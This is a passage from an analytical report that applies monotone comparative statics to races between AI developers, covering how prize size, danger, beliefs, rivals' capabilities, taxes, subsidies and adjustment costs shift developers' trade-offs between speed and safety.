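The critical size is three firms. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first and brings forward the date at which anyone reaches AGI. With ten times the resources, AGI arrives soon in any case, so moving the date matters less. In a race between two firms, both expect to gain from AGI's arrival and choose speed partly to bring it closer. That reason weakens as resources grow, so they shift towards safety. In a race between six, all expect to lose from AGI's arrival and hold back on speed to postpone it. They shift towards speed as postponing it matters less.

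In both cases, each firm spends more on both speed and safety when its resources grow, as Quah's result would suggest for a single developer. The doom risk depends on the proportion of safety to speed, which moves in opposite directions in the two cases.

The critical number of firms in this small model is 2 plus the ratio of the value of a safe win to each firm's loss from doom. It would be 4 if that loss were half the value of a safe win, and 2.1 if the loss were ten times that value.

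Conditional risk can also fall while the risk by a given date rises. With two firms, the tenfold increase in resources cuts the conditional doom risk from 24 to 21 percent but raises the chance of doom within the first ten years from 9 to 21 percent, because AGI is much more likely to arrive in that time.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn conclude that limits on computing power do not always help, and Dziuda suggests both reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. They also find that a firm that can credibly commit to developing more slowly and safely may lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. A public project that puts safety before speed can have a similar effect on private competitors.

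## What breaks when payoffs are added together?

A developer rarely knows whether its technology is safe. Suppose that in a safe world, speeding up raises its payoff by 3 when the parameter is low and by 1 when it is high. The parameter might be the number of competitors selling similar products. In a dangerous world, speeding up lowers its payoff by 2 at either value. Single crossing holds in each world, because speeding up is better at both values in the safe world and worse at both in the dangerous one. But if the developer gives the two worlds equal weight, the sum of the gains falls from +1 to −1, so it speeds up when the parameter is low but not when it is high, and single crossing fails.

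Increasing differences survive addition, because two gains that never shrink as the parameter rises add up to a gain that never shrinks. Single crossing may not survive, because it restricts only the sign of each gain, and the sign of a sum depends on the sizes of its parts. Restricting only the sign is also why single crossing survives any strictly increasing rescaling of the payoff. The failure under addition matters when a developer averages over several possible worlds, and when a government adds a tax or subsidy to the payoff.

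### Which sums keep single crossing?

Let G be the gain from speeding up in the safe world and L the loss in the dangerous one. If the developer gives the safe world probability q, its expected gain is qG − (1 − q)L. With the numbers above, this gain is positive at the low value of the parameter if q is above 40 percent, and at the high value if q is above 67 percent. A developer whose q is between 40 and 67 percent slows down as the parameter rises.

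The break-even probability depends on the ratio L/G, which rises from 2/3 to 2 in the example. Quah and Strulovici show that every weighted sum of two single crossing gains has single crossing if and only if, whenever one is positive and the other negative, this ratio of loss to gain never rises with the parameter. They call this condition signed-ratio monotonicity.

In their proof, the safe world has weight α and the dangerous one has weight 1, so the sum is αG − L. If the ratio L/G rises between t and t′, setting α to the ratio's value at t makes the sum zero at t and negative at t′, so single crossing fails. If the ratio does not rise and the sum is at least zero at t, then α is at least L/G at t, and therefore at least L/G at t′, so the sum is at least zero at t′ too. The same argument with strict inequalities shows that if the sum is positive at t, it is also positive at t′.

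The condition can hold even when gains shrink. If the gain in the safe world falls from 3 to 2 while the loss in the dangerous world falls from 2 to 1, the ratio of loss to gain drops from 2/3 to 1/2, and no set of beliefs makes the developer slow down. With more than two worlds, checking each pair is enough, because we can split the total into parts that each combine at most one losing world with one gaining world.

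Averaging can also give a payoff extra peaks. If the payoff peaks at a low speed in the dangerous world and at a high speed in the safe one, and falls off steeply around each peak, the average may have a peak near each. The test on marginal payoffs in Section 2 needs a single peak, so it could give the wrong answer for the average payoff even if the developer's payoff passes it in every world. Choi and Smith (2017) extend the ratio condition to this problem and find that the average keeps a single peak if each payoff's rising part is more risk-averse than every payoff's falling part.

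### The link with risk aversion

An invented numerical example helps show why risk aversion matters. A developer chooses between a small and a large launch. The small launch earns 4 whatever the demand. The large one earns 9 if demand is strong and 1 if it is weak, with equal probability. The developer's satisfaction from a profit of z is −(13 − z)², so each extra unit of profit adds less satisfaction than the one before. A government then gives the developer a grant of 1, whichever launch it chooses.

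| | Without the grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, small launch | −81 | −64 |
| Satisfaction, large launch, strong demand | −16 | −9 |
| Satisfaction, large launch, weak demand | −144 | −121 |
| Average satisfaction, large launch | −80 | −65 |

The developer chooses the large launch without the grant and the small one with it. The grant does not change which launch is better under strong or weak demand. But it raises the ratio of satisfaction lost from a large launch under weak demand to satisfaction gained under strong demand, from 63/65 to 57/55, which violates the ratio condition.

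This developer becomes more averse to a given gamble as it gets richer, the opposite of what economists usually assume. Quah and Strulovici show that a monopolist unsure of demand never reduces its output when its costs fall, if its aversion to a given gamble weakens as it gets richer and buyers in good times pay more and react less to price. This holds even if the firm likes risk and its payoff has several peaks.

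Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, give the general connection between risk aversion and the aggregation of single crossing. In their setting, a parameter changes how a decision-maker values outcomes. By the standard definition, the decision-maker becomes no less risk-averse if every certain outcome that is at least as good as a gamble stays so as the parameter rises. They prove that this holds exactly when the differences between outcomes have single crossing and the differences between each outcome and all the others satisfy the ratio condition. They also add a requirement that the published statement of the aggregation theorem had left out by mistake, that each gain must have single crossing on its own.

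In the race of Section 3, taking the square root of each outcome's value made the developer risk-averse. A developer at speed 0 in that race comes second for certain. So if it prefers speed 0 to every other speed, it will still do so after becoming more risk-averse (we work out this application here). The result does not cover a choice between two positive speeds, because both are gambles.

### When only beliefs change

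Sometimes the parameter changes only how likely each world is, not the payoff in it. Suppose the possible worlds, or states, run from low to high, and the gain from speeding up turns from negative to positive as the state rises. If a developer comes to think higher states are more likely, whether we can conclude that it should not slow down depends on what "more likely" means.

The next table is also invented, and its states are degrees of safety. A developer gains less from speeding up in the safest state than in the middle one, perhaps because rivals can also hurry without risk there.

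| State | Gain from speeding up | Original belief | Belief after report A | Belief after report B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | −2 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Fairly safe | 3 | 45% | 5% | 60% |
| Very safe | 1 | 5% | 45% | 20% |
| Expected gain | | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 |

Report A is good news in an ordinary sense, because it moves probability from the middle state to the highest. Yet it makes the developer slow down, because the highest state adds less to the expected gain than the middle one did. Report B also makes the higher states more likely, but its ratio of new probability to old rises from each state to the next, from 0.4 in the lowest to 1.3 in the middle and 4 in the highest. Under report A, the ratio falls from 1 in the lowest state to 0.1 in the middle, then rises to 9 in the highest.

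A change of beliefs is a monotone likelihood ratio shift if this ratio never falls as the state rises. Such a shift never turns a positive expected gain into a negative one. Let r be the ratio at the lowest state in which speeding up is better. The new expected gain is the sum of each state's old contribution times that state's ratio. Every positive contribution is multiplied by at least r and every negative one by at most r, so the new expected gain is at least r times the old one.

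Quah and Strulovici prove that if the payoff in each higher state interval dominates the payoff in each lower one, then the expected payoff after an upward likelihood ratio shift interval dominates the expected payoff before it. Suppose that, before the shift, the higher of two speeds has at least as high an expected payoff as every speed from the lower one up. The main step in the proof is to show that the higher speed is also at least as good on average as the lower one when we count only the states above any given cut-off.

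Suppose instead that the lower speed beats the higher one on average across the states above some cut-off. Take the speed within the range that is best at the cut-off state. In the states above the cut-off, interval dominance makes this speed at least as good as the lower speed, and so better on average than the higher one. In the states below, the mirror image of interval dominance makes it at least as good as the higher speed. It would therefore beat the higher speed on average across all states, which contradicts the choice of the pair. So the higher speed is at least as good on average in every such upper group of states, and the slope test of Section 4 applies, with states in place of speeds and the likelihood ratio as the rising weight.

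The plant-building firm in Section 4 is an example, since its profits satisfy interval dominance but not single crossing. If the firm has to build before it knows demand, its best capacity rises from 4 to 5 when the chance of high demand passes 75 percent (worked out here). With only two states, any increase in the chance of the higher one is a likelihood ratio shift.

### When payoffs change within each state

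A larger parameter may instead change the payoffs in each state while beliefs stay the same. The ratio condition is then the exact requirement, but it has to be checked for every pair of states and every pair of speeds. Athey (1998), in *Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty*, combines conditions on payoffs and on probabilities that together guarantee the direction of choice. One of her two classes of conditions is log-supermodularity, under which the ratio of a fast speed's payoff to a slow speed's never falls as the parameter rises.

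Averaging keeps log-supermodularity, but only if it holds for all the variables together, including the unknown state. This example, worked out for this report, shows what goes wrong otherwise. Going fast doubles the payoff in a safe world and halves it in a dangerous one, whether the parameter is low or high. Raising the parameter triples all payoffs in the dangerous world. The parameter might be a technology's power, if more power raises the value of success only where the technology is also hard to control.

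| | Slow, low value | Fast, low value | Slow, high value | Fast, high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe world | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Dangerous world | 4 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Sum | 8 | 10 | 16 | 14 |

In each world, the ratio of the fast payoff to the slow payoff is the same at every value of the parameter, so the payoff is log-supermodular in speed and the parameter. But when the payoffs are added together, the developer switches from fast to slow as the parameter rises. The ratio of the total fast payoff to the total slow payoff is an average of the ratios in the two worlds, weighted by the slow payoff in each, and raising the parameter shifts weight towards the world where speed does worse.

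Log-supermodularity of the payoff in the developer's choice, the parameter and the state rules this out. The ratio of the payoff from going fast to the payoff from going slow must be no smaller at higher values of the parameter and in higher states, and an increase in the parameter must raise payoffs by at least as large a proportion in higher states as in lower ones. If the developer's beliefs also depend on the parameter, they must shift upward in the likelihood ratio sense as it increases.

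### Learning how strong a rival is

Governments and companies often learn something about a rival, for example through espionage or a public demonstration. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how such knowledge affects the danger of a race between two states. Each state has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its performance is x − s. The state with the higher performance wins and uses the technology, which works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

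A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η is the enmity between the states. The chance of winning follows a logit contest, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how sensitive that chance is to a lead in performance. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. The model compares three situations: neither state knows either state's capability, each knows only its own, or both know both.

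Before a state finds out its rival's capability, it thinks every value between 0 and μ is equally likely. Afterwards it puts all the probability on one value. The ratio of new to old probability is zero below that value, positive at it and zero above it. Unless the value is at the very top or bottom of the range, the ratio rises and then falls, so the change in beliefs is neither an upward nor a downward shift, and the theorem about beliefs does not give the direction of the state's choice.

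A second obstacle is that the best response does not move in one direction as the rival gets stronger. The following table gives the safety level of a state with capability 1 and enmity 0.5, calculated here from the model's strategies in the limit where the better performer always wins.

| What the state knows about the rival's capability | Its safety level |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the range | 0.67 |
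| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 |

A state that finds it is far ahead can be careful, one that finds it is level cuts almost all safety, and one that is far behind has less to gain from cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects on the overall risk of disaster, and which is stronger depends on the other parameters. With the same enmity and in the same limit, revealing both capabilities lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent if μ is 1, and raises it from 19 to 23 percent if μ is 2 (also calculated here). When capabilities are secret, most of the danger comes from races in which both states are weak, and when they are public, it comes from races in which the two are close. As the range widens, races between two weak states become rare faster than close races do.

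Lower decisiveness favours openness. In the main numerical example, the riskiest situation changes from private to public information when decisiveness, m, rises to 6. A race in which neither state knows even its own capability is also provably never more dangerous than one in which each knows its own.

Their finding on decisiveness, m, is more definite. When capabilities are unknown or private, the risk of disaster always rises with m unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they show only that the risk is higher when the better performer always wins than when the race is close to a lottery. The results differ because the effect of m on the benefit of extra performance depends on whether the rivals are level. By the calculation here, when two states are level, raising m from 1 to 6 increases the rate at which a little extra performance adds to the chance of winning from 0.25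 to 1.5 per unit. For a state that leads by 1, the rate falls from 0.20 to 0.015, because the lead alone nearly guarantees a win. Single crossing therefore holds between decisiveness and corner-cutting for level rivals and fails for unequal ones.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with nuclear weapons. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and accepting more risk. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues infer decisiveness from how confident scientists and officials sounded, and because the United States had entered the war by then, which also raised enmity.

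### When a policy adds a term

A tax on speed or a liability for disasters subtracts an amount from the payoff at each speed, and a subsidy adds one. The direction of the policy's own effect is easy to find when the developer has a single choice. If the payoff at speed x is U(x) − τc(x), where c rises with x, then a higher tax rate τ reduces the gain from every increase in speed, so it never speeds the developer up, whatever the shape of U. The same is true of a liability D that the developer must pay after a disaster, since the expected payment is D(1 − S(x)) and the chance of disaster, 1 − S(x), rises with speed. A tax that takes a fixed percentage of the whole payoff, and refunds the same percentage of any loss, only rescales the payoff and doesn't change the developer's choice.

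It is harder to tell whether the developer still responds in the same direction to everything else. In Section 2, the developer with three speeds raised its speed from 0.2 to 0.3 when its rival sped up. Suppose a government now charges it a licence fee of 1.5 for running at any speed above 0 (this example is worked out here).

| Developer's speed | Payoff after the fee, rival at 0.1 | Payoff after the fee, rival at 0.3 |
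|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.60 |

The faster rival now makes the developer stop. The fee reverses its response although the government charges the same amount against either rival.

A fee or subsidy on speed can break single crossing whenever increasing differences fail. Suppose that for some pair of speeds, the gain from the higher one is smaller at t′ than at t. If the government charges a fee for the higher speed equal to the gain at t, or pays a subsidy if that gain is negative, the two speeds tie at t and the higher one is worse at t′. This violates the weak half of single crossing. Conversely, a fee or subsidy that depends only on speed preserves increasing differences, because it changes the gain by the same amount at every value of the parameter. Single crossing therefore survives every added function of the action if and only if the payoff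 has increasing differences.

If we know that the policy can only make speed costlier, a slightly weaker condition is enough (worked out here). Any gain from moving to a higher speed that is positive at t must be at least as large at t′, and a gain of zero must not become negative. Pairs for which the higher speed was already worse at t do not matter. The developer in the table still fails this condition, because its gain from going from 0 to 0.2 is positive at t and smaller at t′.

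### Comparing two regimes

When a developer makes two choices together, adding a term to the payoff can also destroy quasisupermodularity, the condition under which raising one choice never removes a reason to raise the other. Amir and Rietzke note that this can happen even if the added term depends on only one of the choices. In this report's own example below, a developer chooses how widely to deploy a system and how much work to put into its reliability. The developer pays a tax of 2 for a large deployment and receives a subsidy of 1 for doing a lot of reliability work.

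| Option | No policy | Tax | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scale, little reliability work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large scale, little reliability work | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Small scale, much reliability work | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Large scale, much reliability work | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Without the tax, a large scale is always better than a small one, but with the tax it is better only if the developer does little reliability work. Suppose the developer at first lacks the engineers for much reliability work and later hires them. Without the tax, it deploys at a large scale both before and after hiring them. With the tax, it moves from a large scale to a small one, even though its set of options has moved up.

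We can still compare the tax with the subsidy using Amir and Rietzke's theorem, which requires a quasisupermodular payoff that lies between the two in the single-crossing order. Here the payoff without any policy lies between them, because removing a tax on scale or adding a subsidy for reliability can only make a higher option more attractive.

Let a be a best option under the tax and b a best option under the subsidy. As in Section 5, h combines the larger scale and the larger amount of reliability work found in a and b, and l combines the smaller ones. Write U_T, U_0 and U_S for the payoffs under the tax, no policy and the subsidy. Then

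U_T(a) ≥ U_T(l), so U_0(a) ≥ U_0(l), so U_0(h) ≥ U_0(b), so U_S(h) ≥ U_S(b).

The first statement holds because a is best under the tax. The second and fourth follow from the order of the payoffs, and the third from quasisupermodularity, which the argument uses only once, for the middle payoff. So h is also best under the subsidy. If l were not best under the tax, all four statements would hold strictly, and h would be strictly better than b under the subsidy, which is impossible because b is best there. The best choices under the subsidy therefore lie above those under the tax, in the strong set order. Amir and Rietzke give the exact condition for this result to hold on all sets of options: if a is at least as good as l under the first payoff, h must be at least as good as b under the second.

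Their example is a polluting monopolist that chooses its output and research spending, and faces either a tax on emissions or a research subsidy. Here, deployment scale corresponds to output and reliability work to research. The analogy is close if the tax depends only on scale, for instance on the computing power used to serve customers.

The case is less favourable if the tax depends on the harm the system does, because reliability work then also reduces the tax bill. Here Amir and Rietzke strengthen the assumption on profit from quasisupermodularity to supermodularity. They also require each addition to reliability work to earn the firm at least as much in subsidy as it would save in tax. If the tax rewards reliability more strongly than the subsidy does, it may lead to more reliability work, and the theorem no longer ranks the two regimes.

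By this ranking, a developer deploys at least as widely and works at least as much on reliability under the subsidy. It doesn't determine which policy leads to less harm, because wider deployment increases harm and better reliability reduces it.

The same theorem can compare two decision-makers. Amir and Rietzke use it to show when a monopolist with several products makes less of each product than a planner who maximizes social welfare would. Only the planner's payoff has to be supermodular.

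### The cost of changing course

Changing speed usually costs something, because a lab has to hire people, break contracts or move chips. Dekel and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, adding this cost to the payoff does not reverse the direction of choice, although adding a licence fee can. The developer starts from a choice x₀ that was best before the parameter rose, and moving to x costs C(x − x₀). If the payoff without this cost is quasisupermodular and has single crossing, C is what they call minimally monotone, and a best choice exists, then some new best choice is at least as high as x₀.

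With one choice variable, minimal monotonicity means only that staying put costs no more than any move. Since x₀ was best at the old value, it was at least as good as any lower speed, and by single crossing it still is at the new value. Moving to a lower speed also costs at least as much as staying, so it cannot be better.

This logic did not apply to the fee because the fee was charged on speed, not on changes in speed. When its rival speeds up, the developer with three speeds gains only 0.02 from moving from 0.2 to 0.3. A cost of changing speed above 0.02 would keep it at 0.2, but no such cost could make it stop.

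With several choices, minimal monotonicity requires that cancelling all the upward parts of a change, or all the downward parts, never raises its cost. The cost may be a fixed sum for any change, grow with the size of the change, or rule out some changes, and it need not be convex. Suppose that x is a best new choice, and that each component of x below its level in the starting choice x₀ is raised to that level. Quasisupermodularity and single crossing ensure that this does not lower the payoff before costs, and minimal monotonicity ensures that it does not raise the cost. The modified choice is therefore also best, and no component is below its level in x₀.

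The condition fails when moving resources between uses costs less than adding more. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a firm that can exchange menus between its shops for free but must pay to print new ones. A lab could face the same situation with chips. In an example invented for this report, a lab starts with one cluster on research and two on safety. It can move clusters between the two uses for free, but adding a cluster costs 3. It then gets a new bonus of 4 if it uses two clusters on research.

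| Clusters on research and on safety | Payoff before the bonus | Payoff after the bonus | After the bonus, less the cost of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

If new clusters were free, the lab would add one to research and keep two on safety. Because they cost money, it moves one from safety to research instead. Keeping both clusters on safety would mean buying a new one for research, which costs more than moving one.

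Dekel and colleagues also compare short-run and long-run responses. If the cost of adjusting is monotone, meaning that going part of the way in any dimension never costs more than going the whole way, some optimal short-run response lies between the old choice and the long-run one. Minimal monotonicity alone does not guarantee this. Suppose a lab runs one cluster, would ideally run 1.6 after a shock, and can add only whole clusters in the short run. It may go to two at first and come down to 1.6 once it can rent a fraction of a cluster.

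The same holds for a developer that plans ahead. If the parameter varies between its old value and a higher one, some optimal path keeps the developer's choice between the best choice for the old value and the best choice for the higher one. It also holds for successive managers who each care only about their own term. They adjust in the same direction as a manager who looks further ahead, although under somewhat stronger assumptions they may adjust more slowly.

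## How does a developer respond to a larger prize or a greater danger?

We can now test the race payoff from Section 1, one parameter at a time, with the rival's speed held fixed. Without a separate cost of speed, the payoff is

U(x) = q(x)W + r(x)B,

where q = Sp is the chance of a safe win and r = S(1 − p) is the chance that the rival wins safely. Going faster always lowers r, because it makes both a disaster and a win for the developer more likely. It may raise or lower q.

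If we compare two speeds, the gain from the faster one is WΔq + BΔr, where Δq and Δr are the changes in the two chances. As Section 2 noted, this is a straight line in W that crosses zero at most once. At W = 0 it equals BΔr, which has the opposite sign to B because Δr is negative, so the sign of B determines the direction of any crossing (this derivation is worked out here):

- If B is positive, the line starts below zero and can only cross upwards. A larger prize never slows the developer.
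- If B is zero, the line starts at zero and never changes sign. The prize has no effect, as Section 3 found.
- If B is negative, the line starts above zero and can only cross downwards. A larger prize never speeds the developer up.

The result holds for any S that falls with speed, any p that rises with it, and any menu of speeds.

Logarithms give the same answer. The cross-derivative of ln U in x and W is

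p′(x)B/[B + p(x)(W − B)]²,

which has the sign of B. This version requires a positive payoff but not that S falls with speed, so it also covers Gan's labs, whose discounting rewards early arrival. Their losing stake, the enterprise value, is positive, so with its rivals' speeds fixed, no lab slows down when the prize grows.

### Three losing stakes

With S = 1 − x and p = x/(x + 1), the best speed is

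x* = √(2 − 2B/W) − 1

whenever this lies between 0 and 1.

| Losing stake, B | Prize, W | Best speed | Safe win | Rival wins safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.15 | 11% | 73% | 15% |
| 1 | 9 | 0.33 | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| 0 | any | 0.41 | 17% | 41% | 41% |
| −1 | 3 | 0.63 | 14% | 22% | 63% |
| −1 | 9 | 0.49 | 17% | 34% | 49% |

When B is 1, a developer that has a disaster loses both its second-place position and its chance of the prize. If the prize is small, second place is most of what the developer could lose, so it goes slowly to protect that position. As the prize grows, second place becomes a smaller part of the possible loss, and the developer accepts more danger.

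When B is −1, the developer would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Going faster improves its chance of winning and makes a disaster more likely to prevent the rival's win, so it goes faster than 0.41, the speed at which a safe win is most likely. A larger prize gives it more to lose from a disaster, so it slows down. If the prize is worth 1 or less, the developer's best speed is 1, where disaster is certain.

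So a larger prize moves the developer's choice towards 0.41, whether it starts above or below that value. This agrees with the result in Section 2 that a larger prize never lowers the chance of a safe win.

### Does losing rank above disaster?

The direction of the developer's response depends only on whether it ranks losing the race above or below disaster. Two analysts who disagree about whether disaster is ten or ten thousand times as bad as losing can still agree that a larger prize doesn't slow the developer.

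B is probably positive for a company that would keep its customers after coming second. The sign is less clear for states. Roussel and colleagues include the winner's advantage as a separate parameter to distinguish a cooperative race from one in which the loser faces geopolitical subordination. In the translation from Section 1, B is negative if this advantage is larger than the gap between a safe win and a catastrophe.

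*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. That tolerance would not show that B is negative. With W = 9 and B = 1, a state choosing between a safe defeat and a sure win that carries some risk of disaster would accept a risk of up to about 89 percent. B is negative only if the state would prefer a certain disaster to a safe defeat.

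In Tan's formulas, a follower with no market share gets 0 if the leader's system is safe and −D if it is not, so losing ranks above disaster. His phrase "certain doom of the follower" would instead suit a negative B. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for world domination. That would make B positive even for a state that expects to be dominated if it loses.

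Their payoff tables for two states that can each race or hold back also show how little some changes in payoff matter. They lower the value of a race between both states from 2 to 1 to account for catastrophic risk, but a state whose rival races still does better by racing, because holding back alone is worth 0. Holding back would be better only if the value of a race between both fell below 0. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint, so a state whose rival holds back no longer gains by racing.

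### When speed has its own cost

Suppose that B = 0 and that speed has a cost C(x), which the developer pays whatever happens. Dividing the payoff by W gives

U/W = S(x)p(x) − C(x)/W.

A larger prize only reduces the weight of the cost, so it never makes the developer slow down. If the cost equals x in the example above, the best speed rises from 0.22 at a prize of 3 to 0.34 at a prize of 9, and approaches 0.41 as the prize grows further. Without the cost, the best speed would be 0.41 at every prize.

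The direction is the same if B is positive, because the gain from a higher speed is still a straight line in W that is below zero at W = 0. If B is negative, the gain at W = 0 is the benefit of denying the rival a win minus the extra cost, which can have either sign. With a cost of cx in the example, a larger prize raises the best speed if c is greater than −B and lowers it if c is smaller (worked out here). For B = −1, an increase in the prize from 3 to 9 raises the best speed from 0.26 to 0.35 if c = 2, and lowers it from 0.51 to 0.45 if c = 0.5. A ranking of the outcomes is therefore not enough to determine the direction when B is negative, and we also need to know how the harm of defeat compares with the cost of chips.

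### When the losing stake changes

Going faster always lowers r, so a higher B reduces the gain from every increase in speed. A developer therefore never speeds up when second place becomes more attractive, whatever the sign of B and whether or not speed has a separate cost. With a prize of 9, the best speed falls from 0.49 to 0.41, 0.33 and 0.15 as B rises from −1 to 0, 1 and 3, and reaches zero at B = 4.5.

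Without a separate cost, raising W and B in the same proportion only rescales the payoff, so a subsidy for AI companies that made the winner and the runner-up richer by the same percentage would not change speed. A subsidy paid only to the winner would change speed unless B is zero.

### A greater danger

To study danger, let S(x) = e^(−hH(x)). H(x) rises with speed, and h multiplies the hazard at every speed by the same factor. Let A(x) = B + p(x)(W − B) be the expected prize, the average value of the race if no disaster occurs. If A is positive,

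ln U = −hH(x) + ln A(x),

and the cross-derivative in x and h is −H′(x), which is negative. A greater danger therefore never speeds the developer up.

The next table uses H(x) = x, W = 9, B = 1 and the same ratio contest as before, with no upper limit on speed.

| Danger, h | Best speed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 31% |
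| 8 | 0 | 0% |

As each unit of speed becomes more dangerous, the developer always slows down, but at first not by enough to keep the risk from rising. Monotone comparative statics shows which way speed changes here, but not which way risk changes.

If A is negative, the direction for any two speeds reverses, because disaster is then better for the developer than the average safe outcome. Without a separate cost, this doesn't change its choice. Speed raises the chances of both winning and disaster, and the developer welcomes both, so it already goes as fast as it can. When it can reach speeds at which A is positive, it prefers them, and the usual direction applies there.

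The reversal occurs when speed directly lowers the developer's payoff. Suppose W = 3, B = −1, the rival's speed is 5, the developer's speed cannot exceed 1, and each unit of speed lowers the developer's payoff by 1. A is then negative at every available speed. As h rises from 0.1 to 1, the developer's best speed rises from 0 to 0.36. At h = 10 it falls to 0.22, because a lower speed is enough to make disaster likely (all calculated here).

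These results assume that h multiplies the hazard equally at every speed. A change that affects some speeds more than others may not always move the developer's choice in the same direction. In Gan's calibration, for example, the labs' equilibrium research share falls and then rises as safety research becomes more productive.

A disaster can also become worse rather than more likely. Lowering the disaster's value by D is the same as adding D to both W and B (Section 1). Like the liability in Section 6, a worse disaster never speeds the developer up. In the race with S = 1 − x, W = 9 and B = 1, the best speed falls from 0.33 to 0.15 when D is 3 and to zero when D is 7.

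### Dangers the developer cannot affect

A danger from outside, such as a pandemic, multiplies the payoff at every speed by the same probability of survival. If speed has no separate cost, this only rescales the payoffs, so the developer's speed doesn't change. If speed does have a cost, the developer slows down or keeps the same speed, because the danger makes it less likely to enjoy the benefits but doesn't reduce the cost.

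The hazard from rival labs enters Gan's payoff in the same way. If a rival became more dangerous without arriving earlier, the other labs would not change their speed. The cancellation in Tan's model, described in Section 4, has the same cause. Tan contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, where holding back avoids the disaster and the value at which a first strike becomes worthwhile rises with the cost of war.

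A danger that arises only if the rival wins, by contrast, never slows the developer, because it lowers the average value of losing, which amounts to a lower B. Tan interprets public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in this way, as claims that their companies must be at the frontier because others would be less careful.

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also has no separate cost. Two firms choose their speeds at every date, and a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes a rising safety threshold. The disaster ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them. In Gan's summary of the result of a two-firm model of this kind, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. This is the same direction found here for one developer.

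Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, find the same direction among developers who copy more successful ones instead of calculating their best choice. An unsafe developer saves the cost of precautions and works faster, but may lose everything in a setback. Unsafe behaviour disappears when setbacks are likely enough. If the prize is large and close, and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, safe behaviour spreads only when the probability of a setback exceeds 78 percent, although developers would all be better off if everyone were safe once it exceeds 33 percent. Neither threshold depends on the size of the prize, because a developer who loses the race or has a setback gets almost nothing. We interpret this as B = 0.

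In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option in every treatment, even when the maximum private risk was 0.9. This does not contradict the predicted direction, since a developer can become more cautious as the danger grows and still take large risks, as in the table above.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, analyses a race in which safety directly lowers a team's chance of winning. The set-up is the two-state model of Section 6 with n teams, in the limit where the better performer always wins. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s, and the team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

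The payoffs are also the same: 1 for a safe win, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for another team's safe win, where e is the enmity between teams. In our terms, e = 1 − B/W. Another team's safe win is as bad as a disaster when e = 1 and would be worse if e were above 1, a case that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman leave out.

A team's choice of safety never rises with enmity e if its rivals' choices are fixed. When the team compares two safety levels, e affects the gain from the higher one only if the team would win at the lower level and lose at the higher one. A higher e then makes losing worse, which reduces that gain.

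The equilibria, in which every team responds to the others, have the same direction. If no team knows any capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises the chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cost is an extra risk ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Setting εse/μ equal to ε/n gives

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. The prize affects this formula only through e. With two teams and μ = 1, raising W from 3 to 9 has the following effects (calculated here, including the extension to enmity above 1).

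| Losing stake, B | Enmity at W = 3 | Enmity at W = 9 | Safety at W = 3 | Safety at W = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

These are the same three cases as before, with less safety in place of more speed.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To win, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of nearly s − Δ. Losing gives it (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader if es is at most Δ, so the highest safety the leader can choose without being undercut is Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, this is 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 and 0.2 at an enmity of 1.

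### A trailing team that catches up

A team's own capability has no such fixed effect. In an example worked out for this report, a rival has capability 1 and safety 0.8, so its score is 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the scores tie, the team whose choice we are studying wins.

| Own capability | Payoff at safety 0.5 | Payoff at safety 0.8 | Payoff at safety 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
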